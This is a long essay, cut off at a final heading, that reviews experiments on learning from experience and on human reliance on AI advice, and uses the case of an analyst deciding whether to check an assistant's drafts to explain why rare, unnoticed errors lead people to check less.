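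*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying. The experiment gave 100 students a set of gambles, including a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read a description of the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who could try out each button as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. Each of these groups had 25 people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large and the other gambles mostly gave similar results.

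Part of the explanation is that people stop looking too soon. Across the six problems, they typically tried the buttons 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would imply. This is expected with small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with an outcome that has a 10% chance, 392 of them will see that outcome less often than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often. How often people happened to see the rare outcome also affected their choices. Of the 25 people who tried out the gamble with the loss of 32, 12 saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

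Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even when they have seen them as often as their probability predicts. They are replying to some critics who have argued, roughly, that people reason sensibly from small, unrepresentative samples and that more evidence would correct them. Hertwig and colleagues had already found one possible reason for the underweighting. People gave more weight to what they had seen recently, and a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, however long the record. The average payoffs in the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

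### The naïve sampler

The naïve sampler model is a simple account of such choices. On the first occasion, a person chooses at random. On each later occasion, she recalls a few past cases at random and chooses the option that would have done best on average in those cases. The number of cases she recalls varies between choices, with every number from one to *K* equally likely. *K* is the model's only free parameter, and earlier research put it at 9, so a person recalls five cases on average.

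Suppose someone tells the analyst each evening whether that morning's draft contained an error and whether a check would have caught it, so she has full information about the drafts she accepted as well as those she checked. But when she decides whether to check the next draft, she thinks back to only five mornings. The chance that they include an error she caught or could have caught is 1 − 0.984⁵, or 7.7%. Otherwise she remembers only mornings when checking was wasted effort, or would have been. Averaging over samples of one to nine mornings gives almost the same figure, so in the long run she checks about 8% of her drafts.

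Over a thousand drafts, this person gains only about 46 of the 600 available from checking everything. She doesn't improve with practice, because she recalls the same number of cases however many she has stored. The naïve sampler differs here from the learner with a fixed learning rate, who might at least stay keen on checking for several weeks after a catch.

In *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, Blavatsky finds that Barron and Erev's results agree surprisingly well with an even simpler rule that compares relative probabilities. If the analyst chose whichever option comes out ahead more often, she would never check. Both rules ignore the size of the loss that checking occasionally prevents, which is most of what makes checking valuable.

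### Experiments with a Check button

*Click Or Skip* (Roth, Wänke and Erev, 2016) tested these ideas on choices described to participants as checking. In each of three studies, 48 people, mainly students, made 100 choices between a button marked "Check" and one marked "Continue". They received about $7 for taking part and gained or lost about half a cent for each point. Nobody told them what checking cost or what it could achieve. After each choice, the screen showed their payoff and the *forgone payoff*, which is what the other button would have paid.

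The first study imitated a customer who can accept a short online contract immediately or look for hidden charges first. Accepting without checking gained 2 points nine times out of ten and lost 11 points otherwise. Checking used up 1 point but cancelled any hidden charge, so it gained 1 point on an ordinary trial and lost 1 point on a trial with a charge. The second study imitated reading a text message while driving, which satisfies one's curiosity and is usually harmless but occasionally ends badly. The third imitated someone who has found a hotel bargain and risks losing it by looking further.

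| | Study 1: hidden charges | Study 2: text message | Study 3: hotel bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, 90% / 10% of trials | +2 / −11 | 0 / 0 | +1 / +11 |
| Check, 90% / 10% of trials | +1 / −1 | +1 / −10 | +2 / +1 |
| Average payoff, check against continue | 0.8 against 0.7 | −0.1 against 0 | 1.9 against 2.0 |
| Trials on which checking was better | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Checking on the first trial | 71% | 73% | 75% |
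| Checking over all 100 trials | 41% | 64% | 64% |
| Naïve sampler's prediction | 34% | 64% | 64% |

Participants in all three studies started out in favour of checking, presumably because it sounds sensible. In Study 1, the checking rate fell from 71% on the first trial to 54% on the second and 23% on the third. By the third trial, only about 19% of people would have met a hidden charge, so most had only seen checks lose them a point. Roth and colleagues suggest that the first check may also have satisfied people's curiosity about the button. That can't explain the whole pattern, though, because people in the other two studies kept checking well over half the time.

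People checked too little in Study 1, where checking had the higher average payoff, and too much in Studies 2 and 3, where it had the lower one. Neither a general dislike of checking nor a general liking for it would produce this pattern. Some theories also predicted a different result in Study 1. If people disliked uncertainty, for example, they should have checked more than the naïve sampler does. If they gave rare losses extra weight, as they tend to when they read about the odds, they should have checked even more. They checked 41% of the time, which was somewhat more than the 34% the naïve sampler predicted but significantly less than half.

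The forgone payoffs matter most for the third premise. A participant who pressed "Continue" and met a hidden charge immediately saw the 11-point loss beside the 1-point loss that checking would have brought. Checking still fell below half even though nobody could miss this comparison, so the rarity of the charges was enough to discourage it. Telling the analyst promptly about every error that got through would give her the information she needs to work out that checking is worthwhile, but she may not use it that way.

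However, the difference in average payoff was very small. The number of hidden charges in 100 trials varies by luck, and checking comes out ahead in only about 55% of such runs. Even a participant who remembered every trial perfectly would therefore have checked about half the time in all three studies, so people can hardly be blamed for missing the advantage. The stronger evidence is the gap between 41% and 64%, which runs in the opposite direction from the average payoffs and is too large to attribute to bad luck.

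A later experiment used rarer losses, closer to the analyst's 2% error rate. In *On the impact of experience on probability weighting in decisions*, people made choices such as 59 for certain against a gamble that paid 60 with a probability of 98% and 10 otherwise. Both options are worth 59 on average. The researchers also subtracted a small random amount from each option and varied how the two amounts were related. With experience, people came to prefer the gamble only when this relationship made it beat the certain option most of the time. So rare losses discourage caution only when caution also turns out slightly worse most of the time, as it does when a check takes effort and finds nothing.

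### Giving up on things that rarely pay

In the studies with a Check button, people saw what they had missed. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) studied a task in which participants saw only the result of what they chose. Twenty students each pressed one of 144 unmarked keys on a screen in each of 100 trials. A key could bring a gain or a loss the first time a student pressed it, and nothing after that. Students could therefore explore by trying a new key or play safe by returning to an old one.

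In one version, trying a new key usually cost 1 shekel but paid 10 one time in ten, so exploring was worthwhile on average. In the other, a new key usually paid 1 shekel but occasionally cost 10, so exploring lost money on average. Every student played both versions. By the last 20 trials, they tried new keys 31% of the time when exploring paid on average and 69% of the time when it didn't. Fifteen of the 20 students explored more in the version where exploring lost money on average.

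An analyst who keeps checking drafts without finding errors is in the same position as the first group. Most of her checks take a little effort and find nothing, but the rare success would more than make up for them. The students gave up exploring even though they could see the 10 shekels when they found them, whereas an analyst who catches an error has to imagine the loss she prevented.

Exploration can also decline when there are no rare events to neglect. In a second experiment, with 20 different students, a new key always had the same result. When new keys always paid 1 shekel, exploration still fell from 86% of trials at the start to 75% at the end. Teodorescu and Erev think that people explore a new environment to learn about it, and do so less over time. An analyst might likewise check many of an assistant's drafts in her first week to find out how good it is, then check fewer once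 she thinks she knows. We should therefore expect some decline in checking even from someone who gives rare errors their proper weight.

The same experiment also varied the stakes. In one condition a new key always cost 1 shekel, and in another it always cost 10. By the end, students tried new keys on 13% of trials in the first condition and 17% in the second, which was not a significant difference. It mattered that exploring lost money, but the size of the loss made little difference. If checking works in a similar way, making each missed error more expensive might do less to keep an analyst checking than the average payoff would imply. However, this evidence comes from a game with keys, and losing 10 shekels once is much less serious than losing a client.

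### Learning to reject good recommendations

So far, the option people came to prefer could also be called the lazy one. Perhaps experience just makes people more willing to go along with whatever they are offered. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) tests this well, because accepting a recommendation was the cautious choice in its experiments.

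In two online studies of 180 and 165 people, participants made 100 choices between an ordinary option and one the screen recommended as the default. The options swapped sides at random, so only the label distinguished them. After each choice, participants saw both payoffs. For one group, the recommended option was always better by 0.1 points. For the other group, the recommendation was protective. Rejecting it earned 1 point more on 90% of trials but 10 points fewer on the other 10%, which made rejecting it worse by the same 0.1 points on average.

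People accepted the recommendation that was always better on 88% of trials in the first study and 89% in the second, but they accepted the protective one on only 36% and 33%. Judged by average payoff, both groups had equally good reason to follow the advice. The group given the protective recommendation would have done better without the label. Because the options changed position, someone who ignored the label would have picked the better option half the time, whereas participants used it to find the worse option more than half the time.

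In the second study, the computer had already selected the recommended option, and participants had to change it if they wanted the other. On the first trial, 90% left it alone. By the third trial, only 38% of those with the protective default left it alone, even though rejecting it took an extra click. Accepting saved no time, because the researchers made everyone wait two seconds before moving on.

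These results support the learning rule and count against a general tendency to accept advice. People moved towards whichever option usually turned out better, which here was rejecting the advice. With AI drafts, accepting usually turns out better, because checking takes effort and nearly always finds nothing. But an assistant might also give protective advice, such as recommending every morning that the analyst phone the client to confirm a figure. If the call rarely changed anything, the same rule would lead her to ignore the recommendation. The same person may therefore accept AI drafts too readily and follow protective advice too little.

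In the first study, acceptance of the protective default fell to about 25% during the first 20 trials, then recovered to about 40%. Roth, Waldman and Erev attribute the recovery to people who draw on larger samples and so benefit from a longer record. The second study found a similar but smaller rise, which could have been due to chance. Some people who stop checking early might therefore start again if they kept seeing what they were missing.

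The researchers also looked into which past cases people rely on. A few people may react strongly to the latest result and lower the average for everyone. If so, the people who reacted most to recent outcomes should also have rejected the protective default most, but the researchers found no significant sign of this in either study. They prefer the explanation that people look for past cases that resemble the present one, and there may be only a few of those. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) acknowledge in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* that studies comparing the explanations have reached conflicting conclusions.

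If an analyst decides whether to check based on her latest drafts, one caught error should make her careful for a few days, whatever she is working on. If she bases the decision on similar drafts, she may stay careful for much longer, but only when a draft reminds her of the bad one.

### From points to drafts

None of these participants checked anything in the ordinary sense. In the studies with a Check button, people lost points for checking, and each trial took three clicks whether or not they checked. Roth, Wänke and Erev designed the trials this way to rule out impatience, boredom and overconfidence as explanations. Their findings are therefore good evidence about how rare errors affect checking, but provide no evidence about the effect of mental effort. An analyst's check also requires her to read closely for half an hour, and she may get better at it or grow to dislike it.

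The stakes were also tiny. The hidden charge in Study 1 was about 5 cents, and each session lasted less than half an hour. The researchers cite earlier work in which people behaved much the same whether they stood to lose time or money, and a study in which consumers made only one choice per day and still underweighted rare events. These findings make the quick pace of the experiments less of a worry, but they don't show what people do when they could lose their job over a mistake.

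Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, list several ways everyday choices differ from these games. Results arrive late, people know things before they start, and other people's experiences influence them. These differences can reverse people's preferences. In the laboratory, people who learn from experience tend to avoid options with a small chance of a large gain, but stock market investors seem to favour shares that resemble lottery tickets. When a choice involves strong feelings, as with a medicine that has unpleasant side effects, people seem to focus less on probabilities and more on the worst possible outcome. An analyst who once had to apologise to a client for a wrong figure may remember it every time she opens a draft. In the terms of the naïve sampler, her sample would not be random, because it would nearly always include the bad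 case.

Behaviour outside the laboratory gives the account some support. Roth, Wänke and Erev cite research which found that fewer than 1% of people look at software licence agreements before accepting them, and that those who do open a long one tend to give up within seconds. People learn from experience that ignoring such texts normally has no bad consequences. They are not necessarily making a mistake, because reading a licence may take more effort than it is worth even on average.

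It is also unclear how far these results apply to the analyst, because hidden charges turned up on 10% of trials, while her checks find an error only 1.6% of the time. The naïve sampler predicted a checking rate of 34% for Study 1, where participants actually checked 41% of the time. It implies that the analyst would check only about 8% of her drafts. The experiment with 2% losses makes such a low rate more believable, but its participants were choosing between sums of money, and nobody has tested the 8% prediction.

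People also varied widely around these averages. In Study 1, participants checked on 41% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and half checked on about a third of trials or fewer. When the researchers fitted the naïve sampler to each person separately, the best value of *K* was typically 9 but ranged from 1 to at least 55. A person at the bottom of that range relies on a single remembered case, while someone at the top draws on 28 or more on average and would check roughly a third of her drafts in the running example.

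First impressions also lasted to some extent. In the experiments with recommended defaults, people who accepted the recommendation in the first two trials were more likely to accept it in the last 20, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.27. Some analysts in an office may therefore stop checking within days while others keep checking for years, even if they all use the same assistant and their checks find no errors. The experiments explain why more analysts should stop than continue when errors are rare, but an employer cannot use them to identify which analysts will stop.

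## Unnoticed errors make acceptance look safe

Participants in the experiments with a Check button saw every loss immediately, but an analyst who accepts a wrong draft usually does not. Some errors surface months later, some surface promptly but get blamed on something else, and some never surface. Some would have been revealed only by a check, so by accepting the draft she gives up the evidence that she should have checked it.

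### What accepting appears to cost

In the running example, accepting loses 2 per case on average and checking loses 1.4. These averages count every loss, including losses that fall on a client or that nobody traces to the draft. Suppose the analyst learns only from the losses she notices, and that she notices a share *u* of the errors that slip through. If a draft brings no bad news, she assumes it did no harm. In her experience, then,

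accepting costs 0.02 × u × 100 = 2u per case

checking costs 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 × u × 100 = 1 + 0.4u per case

If she notices only 10% of the errors that slip through, accepting appears to cost 0.2 per draft and checking 1.04. Over a thousand drafts, she would think accepting had saved her 840, when it had cost her 600 more than checking.

| Share of escaped errors she notices | Apparent cost of accepting | Apparent cost of checking | Which looks better |
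|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.40 | Checking |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.32 | Checking |
| 62.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Neither |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.12 | Accepting |
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.04 | Accepting |

Checking looks better only when 2u is greater than 1 + 0.4u, so *u*, the share of accepted errors that she notices, must exceed 1/(q × d × 100), or 62.5%. Dividing the break-even error rate, 1.25%, by the actual error rate, 2%, gives the same figure. Someone who notices one error in ten has the same experience as someone who notices every error made by an assistant that is wrong 0.2% of the time, and at these stakes an assistant that good isn't worth checking. If a missed error causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 6.25%, so she can fail to notice most errors and still learn that checking is worthwhile.

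When people are unlikely to notice errors, catching one can also seem less rewarding. If nine out of ten earlier errors seemed to do no harm, the analyst may value a catch at 10 instead of 100. At 1.6 catches per hundred checks, checking then seems worth an average of 0.16 per check, much less than the effort.

More experience does not correct this bias. In a year of 250 drafts, an analyst who accepts everything lets through about five errors. If she heard about every error, she would have less than a 1% chance of hearing of none that year. If she hears about one in ten, the chance is 61%. After ten years she will have let through about 50 errors and heard of about five, and her estimate of the loss from accepting will probably still be close to 0.2. A longer record can correct for an unlucky run of checks that find nothing, but it only makes her more certain of this wrong estimate.

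If she knew *u*, she could correct the number herself by multiplying the errors she hears about by ten. But to find out what share of errors she misses, she would have to go back and check old drafts.

The calculation also assumes that she is as likely to notice a large error as a small one. Suppose that two of the 20 errors in a thousand drafts cost 910 each and the other 18 cost 10 each, for the same total of 2,000. If she notices only the two large ones, she still notices just 10% of the errors, but accepting now appears to cost 1.82 and checking about 1.36, so she keeps checking. Her choice therefore depends on the share of the total loss she notices, rather than the share of errors. Large errors probably attract more attention in most offices, though a client can also act on a badly wrong valuation and never learn of the error.

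How she interprets hearing nothing about a draft matters even more. If she ignored those drafts instead of counting them as harmless, complaints would be her only evidence about accepting. Each complaint would raise her estimate of the harm from accepting, and nothing would lower it, so she would probably end up checking too much. The fourth premise therefore holds only if people take silence as a good sign, or at least start out trusting the assistant and hear too little to change their minds.

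### Late errors and misplaced blame

Financial, dietary and career advice can take a long time to prove right or wrong, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They add that the results of job applications and business decisions depend on many things besides the advice, so a failure may not clearly show that the advice was bad. Some decisions prevent people from ever learning the result, as Lu and Yin (2021) note in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. For example, a college that rejects an applicant on a model's recommendation cannot find out how the applicant would have done.

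Blaming an AI error on something else has the same effect as not noticing it. Suppose the analyst learns of 80% of the errors that slip through, which is enough to keep her checking. If she blames half of those on a confusing filing or a client who changed the template, only 40% of the errors count against accepting the advice unchecked, and accepting again looks better than checking.

Delay can mislead her more than this, even if she hears about every error. Suppose she checks a random half of her drafts, and complaints arrive weeks later, when she no longer remembers which drafts she checked. She loses an average of (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 per draft to errors. If she spreads that loss evenly over both options, her total loss per draft appears to be 1.2 when she accepts and 2.2 when she checks, because checking adds 1 for effort. She then sees no benefit from checking but still counts the effort,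 which she felt on the day. She could prevent this particular mistake by noting in each file whether she checked it.

People may also learn less from a result when the choice was not theirs. Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019), in *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, had 20 participants press a left or right key. One key gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and these odds occasionally swapped without warning. On some trials an arrow showed participants which key to press, and on others they could choose. Both kinds of trial had the same odds, and the researchers told participants to learn equally from both.

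In the best-fitting model, participants' learning rate was highest after free choices, lower after instructions they agreed with, and lowest after instructions to press the key they thought was worse. Sidarus and colleagues suggest that people may learn more from the consequences of actions driven by their own intentions. The evidence for this exact pattern is modest because the model best described only an estimated 44% of participants.

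Accepting AI advice differs somewhat from obeying an instruction, because the analyst can refuse. The experiment also included irrelevant arrows, pointing left or right beside the central one, that were closer to suggestions. Participants followed them on 52.7% of free choices, slightly more than chance, but going against them had no robust effect on how much participants learned from the result. The finding about instructions may therefore apply best to an employee whose manager tells her to use the assistant's figures.

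Even for that employee, a lower learning rate would not create the bias described above. If she learns at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, a noticed loss of 100 moves her estimate about half as far, but the effect takes longer to fade, so her estimate has the same long-run average. She is slower to find out that an assistant has become worse.

### When only a check would reveal the error

Suppose now that errors in accepted drafts are never discovered, but that an analyst counts each error she catches as preventing a loss of 100. A thousand such analysts each check 20 drafts and average their results. About 724 of them find no errors and value a check at −1. The other 276 find at least one error and value a check at 4.8 on average. Nearly all the analysts' estimates are well above or below the correct value of 0.6, but the average of their estimates is correct.

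The 276 then keep checking, and after many hundreds more drafts their estimates fall to about 0.6. The 724 stop, and since they could learn something new only by checking, they still believe a check is worth −1. The average estimate across the whole group is now −0.56, even though every analyst remembered her results perfectly. In practice it would be even lower, because some of the 276 would hit a long run of empty checks and stop too.

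Denrell and March (2001) call this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March propose that learning itself can produce the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to character or culture, because learners repeat whatever has gone well. As Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, learners who overrate an option find out the truth because they keep choosing it, but those who underrate it stay away and don't find out.

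Checking is the cautious choice, but it resembles a hot stove in that its results are erratic. It brings a small loss nearly every time and a large gain occasionally. Accepting brings the same result every day if nobody hears about the errors.

This can happen even if the analyst still checks some drafts. Denrell extends the argument to learners who choose an option less often when they think poorly of it. If analysts disappointed with checking check one draft in ten and satisfied ones check them all, the disappointed ones take ten times as long to discover a mistake in their estimate of its value. The same effect can lead people to underrate the assistant. Someone who gives up on AI after one embarrassing error will not find out that later versions have improved.

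Some learners correct a bad estimate of the value of checking by chance. In the LVOC model, people experiment with effort less as they grow more certain of its value, so an analyst who has just started using an assistant is more likely to correct such an estimate than one who has used it for years.

Checking a few drafts at random, whatever she currently believes, would keep giving the analyst some evidence. But errors are so rare that one person learns very slowly this way. If she receives one draft each working day and checks one in 20, she needs about four years to make 50 checks, and the chance of finding at least one error in those 50 is only 55%. Fifty analysts who did the same and pooled their results would make 500 checks in about ten months and find around eight errors. That would give them a rough estimate of the error rate, but they would still have to work out how much harm the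 errors would have done.

Reports from other people also help, because an analyst who no longer checks drafts can still hear about errors her colleagues caught. These reports are biased too, since people rarely mention drafts that turned out to be fine. An office that hears only about the errors may come to think the assistant is worse than it is. Finally, someone could tell the analyst the outcomes of the drafts she accepted, which would address all three defects if the news came promptly and covered every draft.

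### Judging an assistant by agreement

People who never learn whether an assistant was right still form an opinion of it. Lu and Yin suspected that they judge it by comparing its answers with their own on questions they feel sure about. They asked 301 online workers to use real speed-dating records to predict whether a participant wanted to see a date again. The workers made their own prediction, saw a model's and then gave a final answer, but never learned which predictions were correct.

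The first 20 cases were ones that people tend to feel confident about. The researchers set the model's answers to match the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. The model was right on 70% of them in all three groups, which was possible because the confident majority was sometimes wrong. It then gave every group the same answers on ten harder cases.

On the harder cases, workers followed the model more if they had seen it agree with them most often than if they had seen it agree least often. The difference was moderate at most (Cohen's d = 0.34 for how often their final answer matched the model's, and 0.49 for how often they switched their answer to match it). Workers who had seen the most agreement also thought the model was more accurate, though it was not, and followed it more even when it was wrong.

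Judging an assistant by how often it agrees with answers you feel sure about can mislead in either direction. Suppose an analyst is right on 90% of the yes-or-no questions she feels sure about and the assistant is right on 98% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4% of the questions. She would conclude that the assistant is wrong 11.6% of the time, nearly six times the true rate, and check far more than she needs to. With other error rates, she could think the assistant better than it is, because she doesn't notice the mistakes they both make. This happens when those shared mistakes outnumber the ones she makes alone.

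The second danger is probably greater for someone who reads a finished draft, because she has no answer of her own to compare with it. People in Lu and Yin's study did have one, because they committed to a prediction before they saw the model's. The analyst reads that revenue rose 4%, finds it plausible and feels that she and the assistant agree. But the errors she misses are mostly plausible ones, so feeling that she agrees is poor evidence that the draft has no errors.

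In a second experiment with 466 workers, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Workers who were told 80% then relied on the model more than those who were told 50%, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer made a significant difference overall. A single accuracy figure was thus enough to override the workers' own impressions, at least when the gap between groups was this large. In offices, the gap would more often be between 98% and 99.5%.

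A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model when they felt sure made people rely on it less if they had agreed with it mostly on cases they felt sure about, but made no significant difference if they had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin conclude that people who generally feel unsure may not be alarmed enough when the model contradicts something they are sure of. A new analyst might accept a figure she is fairly certain is wrong because the assistant seems to know more than she does about everything else.

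*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found much weaker signs that agreement matters. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, with help from an algorithm that was right about 66% of the time in tests. On ten hard cases, the researchers made the algorithm agree with the participant nine times, five times or once. More agreement made people more confident in their predictions if they received no feedback, but its effect on how far they followed the algorithm was small and inconsistent. The result may differ from Lu and Yin's because the cases were hard, and people learn little from agreement when they don't trust their own answers.

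Seeing outcomes had a clearer effect. In half of the experiment's conditions, participants learned after each of the first 15 cases whether the defendant had been arrested again. On the next 15 cases, where nobody received feedback, they followed the algorithm less than participants who had seen no outcomes. Among people whose algorithm had rarely agreed with them, for example, final predictions matched the algorithm's on 66% of cases, compared with 76% without the earlier feedback. An algorithm that is wrong a third of the time makes about five errors in 15 cases, but an assistant with a 2% error rate would make none 74% of the time. Seeing 15 outcomes from that assistant might well make people trust it more.

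### Hiding the outcome of an AI's advice

In the most direct test of the fourth premise so far, Jones and colleagues ran a set of experiments that varied whether people learned that an AI advisor had been wrong. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students answered again and then saw the correct answer.

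On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance. The students had learned something from four results, but most of those the advisor had misled four times in a row still gave in to it. The students had felt very unsure of their original answers to the fifth question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

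The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. An advisor that had always been wrong was now as persuasive as one that had always been right, and a third experiment confirmed this. Jones and colleagues had expected students to pick up some hints anyway, for instance when the advisor contradicted itself or denied something they knew well, but apparently they did not. Overall, people who received feedback followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

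Lu and Yin's findings may explain why the students could not tell the advisors apart. Every advisor, regardless of accuracy, agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so anyone who judged the advisors by agreement would have rated them all the same. Jones and colleagues do not test this explanation.

They also conclude that trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This suggests that people may not need a long period without noticed errors to trust an assistant. An analyst might begin by trusting the assistant and never learn of an error that would change her mind. She would then check little from the first week, and an employer who looked for a gradual decline in checking would not find one. However, five conversations are too few to show the effect of months without noticed errors, and in the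 first experiment the advisor that was always right did become more persuasive, rising from 80% to 95% over the first four questions.

Even immediate feedback does not always change people's minds. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) discusses cases in which corrective feedback about an AI repeatedly fails to change what users say they believe about it. Early results may anchor their later judgments, or new evidence may be too weak to make them change an answer they have already given. They may also be tired of answering the same question. An analyst who has made up her mind about an assistant might therefore hear about an error and carry on as before.

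These experiments measured how often people followed an AI. The students were not supposed to look anything up, so if they distrusted the advisor, they could only question it further or reject what it told them, whereas an analyst who distrusts a draft can open the filings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) finds the same lack of attention to checking across research on AI errors. All 18 studies it tabulates look at whether people relied on the AI, but only six look at whether they tried to verify what it told them. Even checking can give false reassurance. If an analyst's check misses an error that never surfaces, she counts the draft as another good one and overrates both the assistant and her own checking.

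The experiments also don't show how large *u* is in workplaces, where it must depend on who else reads the result. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by an AI. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up citations and a good chance of finding an invented one, while the analyst's client may have no reason to check anything.

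## How checking changes as people gain experience with AI advice

Long before today's chatbots, psychologists studied whether people stop watching reliable machines. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people complete four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the failures well in both conditions.

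That last finding suggests that people missed failures partly because other tasks took up their attention, not only because they had learned that watching was rarely worthwhile. The researchers counted how many failures people caught, not how often they looked at the instruments. Most studies of AI users also record something other than checking.

### Checking, following and trusting

Experience might change how often an analyst checks drafts, how often she accepts wrong ones, or how much she says she trusts the assistant. These can change independently, though researchers often treat one as a sign of the others.

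Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured all three. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with answers an AI model had written beforehand. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had degrees but no medical jobs, so most could not recognise the right answer without checking. They could open links in the AI's answer or search the web in a panel beside it, and the researchers logged both. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw how uncertain the AI was, with one group shown this for the whole answer, one for each step of its reasoning and one for each word.

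People who saw the uncertainty word by word agreed with the AI on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for the group with plain answers, but they did not check significantly less. People who saw it step by step did check less, searching the web on 25% of questions instead of 34% and opening links less often, but they agreed with the AI no more than the plain group did. All four groups reported similar confidence in the AI's answers. A researcher who recorded only agreement and stated confidence would have missed the one change in checking.

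The size of the drop in link-opening is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues report in one passage that the step-by-step group opened links on 32% of questions, but in another they give 12% for questions the AI got right and 20% for those it got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the 32%. The figures for web searches are consistent, and they show that checking less often doesn't always mean checking poorly. The step-by-step group searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong, so they seem to have saved their effort for the answers that needed it. Even so, they gave no more correct answers than the plain group.

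Looking something up did not guarantee a right answer either. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

These people checked far more often than the 8% that the naïve sampler model implies for the analyst. This may be partly because the search panel was right in front of them and the questions were about health. The AI was also wrong half the time. If an analyst had an assistant that bad and caught 80% of its errors, the chance that her first seven checks would all find no errors would be 2.8%, compared with 89% in the running example. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong can test whether people check at all, but not whether they are discouraged from checking when errors are rare.

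### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

The best-known recent experiments on uncritical use of AI also have this high error rate. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought can correct. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

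People with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny instead of forming one's own judgment.

However, they measured whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they checked it. Someone might work through a puzzle carefully and still choose the tempting wrong answer, especially if a chatbot argues that it is right. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. When a chatbot was available and would give the wrong answer, people got 68.5% wrong. The bad advice added about 14 percentage points of error, which is serious but much less than the 80% figure suggests.

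Stated trust predicted behaviour to some extent. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow it when it was wrong. But people weren't told which answers were wrong, and they did not become significantly less confident in their answers when they happened to get more faulty advice.

In a third study, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with the bonus and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers 92% of the time, compared with 88%. If feedback had simply made people suspicious of the chatbot, they would have followed its right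 answers less often too.

This fits the idea that people take more care when they can see their errors and the errors lose them money, but participants received the bonuses and feedback together, so either could have caused the change. Learning about the chatbot also can't fully explain it, because on the one puzzle that each participant solved without the chatbot, the group with bonuses and feedback got 64% right, compared with 42% for the other group. They had evidently started to think harder in general. Their accuracy improved less on puzzles where the chatbot gave bad advice, from 31% to 46%.

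The second study is a problem for a simple cost-benefit account, in which people accept more wrong answers when checking is harder. Some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which made it harder to check the chatbot's answer. They followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for participants without a time limit. Perhaps participants without a limit already checked so little that a deadline could not make them check less.

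In all three studies, people chose whether to consult the chatbot. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that researchers should let people make this choice, because showing them an AI answer they didn't ask for is a different situation. That is a good reason to design experiments his way, but the analyst starts from a finished draft, which is closer to being shown an answer than to choosing whether to consult a chatbot.

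### After a visible error

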